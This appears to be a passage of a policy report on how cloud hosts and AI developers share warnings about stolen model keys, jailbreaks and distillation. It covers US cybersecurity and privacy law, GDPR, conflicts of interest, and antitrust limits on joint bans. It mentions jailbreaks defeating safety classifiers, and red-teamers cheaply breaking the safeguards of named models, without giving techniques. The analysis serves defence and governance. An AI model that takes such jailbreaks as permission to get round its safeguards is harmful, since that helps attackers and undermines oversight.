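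The rule would have helped more against fake accounts opened abroad for distillation. It would have required cloud companies to withhold identity records from third parties, except when sharing threat information with other US cloud companies or relevant consortia. AWS, for example, could have told Google Cloud about a passport used on 50 suspicious accounts. A developer that runs no cloud would have had to belong to such a consortium to receive this information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that criminals could also move to foreign cloud companies, which the department can't regulate, and urged the department to work with allies.

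A newer rule gives some companies a reason to find out who their customers are. Since November 19, 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a license if they know a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that export rules previously didn't stop data centers from renting computing power to customers who couldn't have bought the chips.

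The rule targets customers like INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips through an Indonesian data center. Someone who only sends prompts to Claude would rarely need that much hardware. A company that discovers that a customer has a Chinese parent company must get a license or limit the service, but the rule doesn't require it to warn a developer.

Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House by May (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). The bill would let the department treat remote access to chips as an export, and cloud companies would then have to check their customers. Tan warns that shell companies can hide a customer's real owner.

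### The US law that permits warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015, lets companies share signs of cyberattacks with each other and with the government, but doesn't require them to. The federal cybersecurity agency, also called CISA, explains in its *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) that the law authorizes companies to receive information as well as share it. The law can therefore protect both AWS and Anthropic.

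The law lets companies share a "cyber threat indicator" for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to Mondaq's *Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law*, this wording removed the risk of lawsuits under federal laws against intercepting and disclosing communications. A company that follows the rules can't be sued for sharing the indicator, and the law also protects it from antitrust claims. The company keeps any legal privilege over the information, and regulators can make only limited use of it, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

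In return, the company has to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits when it shares information with the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A phone call to the Treasury secretary, like the one Amazon's chief executive made about Fable 5, would probably not qualify. But Amazon hardly needed the protection, because it was sharing its own test results and no customer data.

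CISA 2015 also leaves contracts in place, including any promise AWS has made to customers not to give their prompts to developers.

As of December 5, 2026, CISA 2015 is in force under a stopgap that runs only to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* describes the uncertainty when the law first expired, on September 30, 2025. Congress has revived it several times since, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan.

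The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, as saying he hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have deterred companies that hadn't started sharing.

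A warning that AWS sends on December 10 would stay protected even if CISA 2015 lapsed the next day. A warning sent during a lapse would not automatically be illegal, but AWS would have to rely on other laws for permission to send it. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* concludes that the legal risk rises most for sharing between private companies, such as a host's warning to a developer.

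### Do jailbreaks and distillation count as cyber threats?

The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability and "a method of defeating a security control". Information about a stolen key fits easily, because the thief has got into a computer system without permission.

A jailbreak is harder to classify. It defeats a safeguard, but the law defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information, and Fable's classifiers mostly protect other people. AWS's lawyers could argue that a classifier that stops Fable from writing malware protects the computers the malware would attack. A customer's lawyers could reply that the control has to protect the system it runs on, and that Fable works just as well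 after a jailbreak as before.

The argument for sharing is therefore strongest for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is weaker for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because that does not threaten any computer system, even though it may be much worse for the world.

Distillation may also fall outside the U.S. Code's (2020) definition of a cybersecurity threat, which excludes anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". That exclusion may not apply to a Chinese AI company with a business contract, since it isn't obviously a consumer. But Anthropic would still have to show an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its information. Its case is fair if the distiller used stolen keys or fake identities, and weaker if the distiller paid under its own name and only broke the terms.

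Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the present definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He still wants Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

### Content and records under US privacy law

If a warning falls outside CISA 2015, the main federal limit is the *Stored Communications Act* of 1986. It restricts what companies that carry, store or process communications for the public may disclose voluntarily. A customer can sue a company that knowingly breaks it for at least $1,000 in damages. The law treats the content of a communication differently from other records about a customer:

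| | To a developer or rival host | To a US government body |
|---|---|---|
| Records, such as a network address | Allowed | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Content, such as a prompt | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies |

AWS can give a suspicious network address to Anthropic more freely than to the FBI, because one purpose of the law was to stop the government from getting people's data by asking companies for it without a court order.

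Several exceptions could matter for misuse. A host can disclose content if the customer consents, or if disclosure is necessary to protect the host's own rights or property, as opposed to Anthropic's. The second exception might cover a thief using the host's computers. A host that believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury can also disclose content, but only to a government body. If AWS found a customer making a nerve agent with Claude, this exception would let it send the prompts to the FBI immediately, but not to Anthropic.

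When a cloud company doesn't volunteer information, US agencies can sometimes get it with a court order. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets them collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad.

Lawyers disagree about how far the 1986 law covers services like Bedrock. It protects content that a customer sends to a company for "computer processing", which seems to describe running a prompt through a model. But the protection does not apply if the company may access the content for any purpose other than storage and processing, and AWS is now allowed to review Fable prompts for abuse. One view is that abuse checks are part of running the service, so the prompts stay protected. The other is that AWS has given itself a separate right to read the prompts, so they are no longer protected.

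In 2024, a California appeals court took a similarly narrow view of the law in a case about Snap and Meta, which use customers' content for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. If the narrow view prevailed for AI services, a host could share prompts more freely under this law, but it would still have to keep its promises to customers.

### European data protection law

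The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a thief, and doesn't distinguish between content and records as American law does. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that even an IP address that changes with each connection can be personal data, if the company holding it has a legal way to find out who was using it.

A company needs a legal basis to share personal data. For security warnings this is usually a *legitimate interest*: the company has a good reason to share, can't achieve the same thing with less data, and doesn't override the person's own interests. The regulation's preamble names network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The new use must also be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. AWS keeps login records partly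 to stop intruders, so using them to warn another victim of the same intruder is much closer to the original purpose than sending Anthropic a list of every customer who uses a rival model.

The company's role also matters. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* handles it on the controller's instructions. When the accounting firm sends a client's invoice to Claude on Bedrock, the firm is normally the controller and AWS the processor. For its own billing and security records, AWS is normally a controller. If AWS sends the firm's prompts to Anthropic on its own initiative, it becomes a controller for that disclosure and needs its own justification for it.

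AWS's reviews of Fable prompts do not fit clearly into either category. AWS decides to look for abuse, which suggests that it is a controller, but it does so under a contract the customer accepted, so it is arguably still following the customer's instructions.

The regulation also generally bars companies from handling data about criminal offences unless a specific law allows it. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers suspected offences. If it does, a shared blacklist of people suspected of stealing AI access would be hard to run in some EU countries.

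Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, requires member states to let companies exchange threat information voluntarily. But EU law has no equivalent of the American clause "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the GDPR still applies to every exchange.

### A stolen key in Ohio and in Munich

Suppose AWS finds the accounting firm's key on GitHub and sees someone using it to run Claude from an unfamiliar network address. AWS wants to give Anthropic the address first, so that Anthropic can look for the same thief on its own API. It then wants to send the prompts, because they seem to contain a new jailbreak.

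If the firm is in Ohio, the Stored Communications Act lets AWS give the address to Anthropic or Microsoft because it is a record. The address also helps to identify a break-in, so CISA 2015 should protect AWS from a lawsuit for sharing it while that law is in force. AWS can leave out the firm's name, which Anthropic doesn't need for its search. If AWS wants to tell the federal government, the Homeland Security channel would be safest.

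The prompts need more care. Some may be the thief's attempts at a jailbreak, while others may contain the firm's payroll, which the thief pasted in to see whether it was worth stealing. AWS could argue that the jailbreak text is an indicator because nobody can describe the method without it. That argument doesn't apply to the payroll, or to 10,000 ordinary chats from people who bought access from the thief. Asking the firm for permission or reproducing the jailbreak in AWS's own account would be safer.

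If the firm is in Munich, AWS can probably still send the address. It should record why Anthropic needs it, send only the address and the relevant times, and check that it may transfer personal data to the US. The address might belong to a hotel or a shared proxy, so Anthropic shouldn't ban everyone who uses it.

AWS should normally not send the Munich firm's prompts to Anthropic without the firm's instructions. It must contact the firm, though, because a processor that learns of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The firm then usually has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. AWS could use the same message to ask whether the firm will let Anthropic see the jailbreak. If the firm agrees, it must still keep its own clients' data out of what it shares.

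Both firms have good reasons to say yes, but a customer using its own account to write ransomware does not, and asking would alert it. With such a customer in Ohio, AWS could rely on consent only if the customer had already accepted terms that allow sharing. AWS could instead argue that the prompts describe a cyber threat. With one in Munich, AWS would have to defend the disclosure as serving its own legitimate interest. The GDPR's preamble recognizes reporting possible crimes to the authorities as such an interest, so AWS would have a clearer legal basis for telling the German police than for telling Anthropic.

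## Conflicts of interest and competition

Even when the law lets AWS warn Anthropic, AWS may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, or to give the warning to someone who could use it against Anthropic. Amazon sells Anthropic computing power, sells Claude to AWS customers, owns part of Anthropic and trains models that compete with Claude. Google and Microsoft are in much the same position.

### Five roles at once

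| Role | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude | Cloud computing for Anthropic | Cloud computing for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Reseller | Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Claude and OpenAI's models on Google Cloud | OpenAI's models on Azure, Claude in Foundry |
| Investor | At least $13 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 | $2.55 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 | $13.75 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 |
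| Customer | Claude, reportedly, for its Alexa voice assistant | Mythos, for defensive security work | OpenAI's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Rival developer | Nova models | Gemini models | Phi models |

The Amazon investment figure comes from Herrera and Nolan. The other two figures come from a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. Those two figures are old, and the investments have probably grown. Microsoft also announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it now has money in two competing developers.

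Cloud providers get back much of the money they invest in AI developers, because the developers spend it on cloud services. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but at least one of the partnerships in the study gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions.

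Suspending a customer can both help and hurt a cloud host. If AWS cuts off a large Claude customer, Amazon loses sales as a reseller and a little value as an investor in Anthropic, but it could gain if the customer switches to Nova, Amazon's own model family.

### Does monitoring reveal a rival's business?

A host that monitors a competitor's model for misuse may learn who uses the model and for what. This is a drawback of early warning only if the host learns something new from monitoring and that information reaches people who build or sell competing models.

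A host learns very little new by monitoring metadata, such as by searching its existing billing records for stolen keys. FTC staff pointed out that a host already sees how much its customers use each model on its platform, including models from developers it has no partnership with. Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models in May 2024.

Prompts reveal more about a customer than billing records do. AWS can see from a bill that an insurance company spends $80,000 a month on Claude. It could see from the prompts that the company uses Claude to check claims, and which claims Claude gets wrong. A team training a competing model would find that very useful. AWS now stores Fable prompts for up to 30 days, which it didn't do when the FTC gathered its evidence between January and September 2024.

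The FTC found signs that hosts are interested in such information. At least one host compared how often customers used its own models with how often they used other companies' models, and used the results in business decisions. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A company in the study described the risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research.

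These hosts got their information by running a platform or through partnership agreements, not by looking for misuse. The staff report does not judge whether anyone broke the law. The report is good evidence that hosts want commercial information about developers, but it doesn't show that security reviewers pass any on.

FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, rejected part of the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he told readers to skip the section on possible future effects or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the study was quick and covered only three partnerships. That is a fair objection to the staff's predictions, but a weaker one to the facts they took from company documents, which Ferguson praised for adding "valuable insights".

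A host can reduce the risk by keeping its security reviewers separate from its model and sales teams. An outside auditor could then check whether anyone who opened Fable prompts also works on Nova. This separation is better at restricting access to files than at keeping reviewers from using what they remember. One company told the FTC that employees placed inside a partner company were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A host might therefore also need to bar reviewers from joining its model team for a while.

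The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, once the European Commission has designated them, from using their business users' non-public data to compete with those users. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should come under the act.

Warnings can also give the developer commercial information. Suppose AWS tells Anthropic that a thief is using a key belonging to an accounting firm, and names the firm. Anthropic could then try to sign the firm up directly, and AWS could lose the sale. AWS can avoid this by sending only the thief's network address and the times of the calls. But without the name, Anthropic can't check whether the firm also has an account on Anthropic's own API that the thief might be using. A neutral intermediary could hold both companies' customer lists and alert them only when the owner of a misused account is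 on both.

### Reasons to report too little

Suppose a customer spends $50,000 a month on Claude through Bedrock, and an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the customer is a distiller. If AWS wrongly suspends the account, it may lose $600,000 in sales over the next year. If AWS does nothing and the customer is a distiller, AWS keeps the sales, and most of the harm falls on Anthropic.

Amazon's investment reduces this problem, because a loss for Anthropic is partly a loss for Amazon. A small developer that sells through Bedrock without Amazon's investment has no such protection. Ownership can also make a host too loyal. Heim and colleagues worried that a host might help a developer it has invested in to mislead a regulator.

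A host's incentive to detect stolen keys depends on who pays for the stolen usage. If a thief runs up a $1 million bill and the victim pays it, the host keeps the revenue, but if the host cancels the bill, it has given away the computing time and has a strong reason to catch the next thief sooner. A rule that made hosts bear part of the cost of thefts they could have noticed would therefore encourage faster detection. It wouldn't make them tell the developer, though, because they can stop the loss by blocking the key.

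Liability can also discourage warnings. If an AWS analyst emails Anthropic on Monday that a customer may be planning an attack, and the customer carries it out before AWS closes the account on Friday, the victim's lawyers will cite the email to show that AWS suspected the customer. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer that analysts put fewer suspicions in writing. Legal protection for sharing warnings helps only partly, because the victim might sue over the provider's failure to act rather than over the email.

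An auditor could check for under-reporting by randomly sampling alerts that the host closed without action. If 5 out of 200 showed clear misuse by large customers and none showed clear misuse by small ones, the host would need to explain the difference.

### Reasons to report too much

A host that competes with a developer could enforce that developer's rules more strictly than its own. It could also report every jailbreak of the developer's model to the government while quietly fixing jailbreaks of its own models.

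Such bias would be hard to spot from suspension rates alone. Suppose AWS suspends 40 of every 100,000 accounts that use Claude and 10 of every 100,000 that use Nova. AWS might be treating Claude's customers unfairly, or criminals might prefer Claude because it is better at hacking. An auditor could test for bias by giving reviewers a mixed set of flagged prompts with the model names removed. If the reviewers still wanted to suspend Claude customers at four times the rate of Nova customers, bias would be an unlikely explanation.

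Customers also need protection, because losing access to Claude may force a company to stop selling its own product. In a fair process, the host would tell the customer which rule it had apparently broken, have someone outside the original team review the decision, and set a deadline of a few days at most for that review. The host could give less detail when an explanation would help an attacker. If the customer wins, the host should send a correction to everyone who received the warning.

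### Amazon's motives in June

Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, although its warning about Fable 5 looks at first like an attack on a rival. Anthropic had filed to go public, and the warning led to the loss of its newest model for more than eighteen days. Axios asked why Amazon would do this to a company it had invested in, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* called it "unusual".

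Most of the public evidence suggests that Amazon was not trying to harm Anthropic. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so a 5% fall in value would have cost an investor about $480 million for each 1% of the company it owned. Amazon also told Anthropic before it told the government, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to cause a surprise shutdown. Jassy had warned Bessent about other developers' models as well.

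Amazon's motives could still have been mixed. Strict rules for the most capable models would have hurt Amazon's own models less if those were less capable. While Fable was unavailable, AWS could sell its customers another model on Bedrock. Amazon also had reason to protect itself, since it sells cloud services to governments and would have looked terrible if it had kept the finding secret and someone had then used it in an attack.

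The public descriptions of Amazon's test mention only Anthropic's models. Running the same prompts on Amazon's own Nova models and a few competing models would have cost little. Officials could ask any host that reports a jailbreak of a rival's model to include such a comparison.

The episode is better evidence on whether hosts will keep quiet. Amazon spoke up even though it had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic. But it was reporting its own experiment, not accusing a paying customer. A host willing to report a jailbreak might still hesitate to report a bank that spends $10 million a year.

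If the other companies that called officials were Anthropic's competitors, their calls would raise a more serious conflict of interest than Amazon's because, unlike Amazon, they may have had no investment in Anthropic to lose.

### When sharing becomes a joint ban

Suppose OpenAI bans a customer for illicit distillation and tells Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic and Google each check their own records and decide for themselves, a customer banned by mistake may still be treated fairly by the other two. But if all three agree to ban anyone that one of them bans, a single mistake can shut a company out of most of the best models.

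If 1,000 honest companies each buy from all three developers, and each developer independently and wrongly bans 1% of them, then each developer bans 10 companies. Without sharing, almost certainly no company loses access to all three developers. If the developers automatically share and enforce one another's bans, about 30 companies lose access to all three.

Distillation is an especially awkward case because the customers who look most like distillers are often building AI models themselves. A start-up that sends Claude 100,000 test questions may be copying it, or may be measuring how its own model compares. Developers wrote the rule against distillation partly to protect themselves from competitors, so when they enforce it together, they are deciding who may compete with them. Joint enforcement could still be justified if the customer is using thousands of fake accounts, which an honest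 start-up has no reason to do.

Companies could also use security talks to agree on the terms they offer customers. For example, if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to store prompts for 30 days, Anthropic wouldn't have had to worry about losing business over its rule, but customers couldn't have avoided the rule by switching from one company to the other. Instead, both companies developed alternatives, and competition probably helped customers.

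### How US law treats security information

Under US antitrust (competition) law, agreements to fix prices are automatically illegal. Courts judge most exchanges of information by the *rule of reason*, comparing how much competition there would be with and without the exchange.

In 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission explained how they apply competition law to companies that share information about cyberattacks. Under their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, they consider why companies share information, what they share and whether sharing is likely to harm competition. Security information is usually technical, such as the network address behind an attack, and is very different from prices, output or business plans, which could help competitors coordinate. The agencies concluded that competition law shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate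 cybersecurity information sharing".

The 2014 statement is based partly on a case from 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit energy research group, wanted its participants to exchange information about security weaknesses and possibly about live attacks. The Justice Department had no objection as long as participants didn't discuss prices, purchasing or future products. The institute also planned not to recommend particular sellers. In a footnote, the 2014 statement warns that companies can't use such an exchange as a "cover" for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

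Most useful warnings about stolen keys would fit easily. Other things that companies might share are riskier:

| What rivals share | Use in stopping misuse | Competition risk |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's network address or a stolen key | High | Low |
| The text of a jailbreak | High | Low |
| The name of a banned customer, with evidence | Sometimes high | Moderate, higher if others ban automatically |
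| A customer's monthly spending | Usually low | High |
| An agreement to ban the same customers | Possibly high | High |
| An agreement that everyone will store prompts for 30 days | Moderate | High |

The statement still offers some reassurance, but it relied partly on general guidelines for cooperation between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The agencies began asking for comments on possible new guidelines in February 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*, their questions covered information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors", both of which matter for shared warnings and bans.

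### How EU law treats it

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans companies from restricting competition through agreements or coordination. Exchanging information can be enough to violate it. In 2009 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about Dutch mobile phone companies, that even a single meeting could break the law if it removed uncertainty about what competitors would do.

Sharing a list of addresses used by thieves should rarely raise competition concerns because it doesn't reveal anyone's commercial plans, but sharing a list of customers and their spending could. If an exchange of information restricts competition, the companies can still defend it by showing that it brings real benefits, that customers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. The companies have to make this assessment themselves, and a mistake can cost them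 up to 10% of their worldwide annual sales.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest two safeguards. A *clean team* is a small group that handles sensitive information and takes no part in the company's commercial decisions. A *trustee* is an independent outsider who receives information from each company and passes on only what the others need. A trustee for AI misuse could receive ten reports about one payment card and tell each developer that the card is suspicious, without saying who reported it or how much the customer spent.

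### The fight over an exemption

Developers say uncertainty about antitrust law already stops useful warnings. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, telling Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". This does not contradict Bloomberg's report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share information to detect distillation, because detecting it and agreeing on a response are separate steps.

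In-house legal review is also slow, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that probably works on a competitor's model may have to wait before warning that company. Getting advice from the antitrust agencies on a specific plan often takes months.

In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain AI risks in good faith and for almost no other purpose. The risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. Companies receiving information would need internal controls on how they use it. If sued, companies would have to prove that they qualified for the exemption.

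The bill would leave out much routine misuse. Reselling stolen access to Claude for sexual role-play probably isn't a covered risk, and neither is distillation of Claude by an American start-up trying to save money.

It also says that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts. But a separate exemption lets companies agree to delay or limit the release or "use" of AI to reduce the same risks, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. The ban on boycotts doesn't mention this second exemption, so companies might argue that refusing a whole class of customers is a limit on use. The bill would keep their notices secret, so a customer they had all refused might never learn why. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them if they couldn't prove their purpose, or if their agreement was likely to make the risks worse overall.

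An article in Just Security supports the bill and argues that its safeguards make abuse very unlikely. People who advised the bill's sponsors wrote the article, so it isn't neutral, but the bill does put the burden of proof on the companies.

Information sharing has become tied to a much more controversial idea, that developers should be able to agree to slow down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in June, already combined the two. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year.

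Critics have mostly attacked the slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and permission to agree on limits. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

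These concerns apply to joint decisions on when to release models and have little bearing on whether AWS should be able to send Anthropic a thief's address. Congress could pass the information-sharing part alone, or the agencies could update their 2014 statement to mention jailbreaks and stolen model keys. New guidance would be quicker than a law, but Just Security notes that it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state laws.

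The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing procedures already leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection or existing law was enough (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

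### Companies outside the group

The Frontier Model Forum's six members don't include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any start-up. Smaller companies also find it harder to afford the lawyers who decide whether a warning is safe to send.

Leaving small hosts out of the warnings weakens security for everyone. If the six members all block a ransomware gang, the gang can move to a small host that has never heard of it. A small host may also have more to lose from acting against a customer, because one customer could provide a tenth of its income. But a host that trains no models and owns no part of a developer has fewer reasons to slant its reports.

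Belonging to the Forum doesn't by itself make a company's models safe. Google helped found the Forum, but FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it did those of Grok 4.5.

The Forum has good reasons to limit what it shares and with whom. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, and a front company could apply to join. But US courts can treat exclusion from a group of competitors as an illegal boycott if the group controls something others need to compete. Warnings about attacks could become something developers need to compete if customers or regulators began to expect every developer to have them.

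The group could share information in tiers. Any verified host or developer could receive stolen keys and network addresses, which help defenders but are of little use to attackers. Companies that wanted jailbreaks would first have to show that they could store them securely. If an independent body set these requirements and heard appeals, the six members wouldn't decide which competitors receive warnings.
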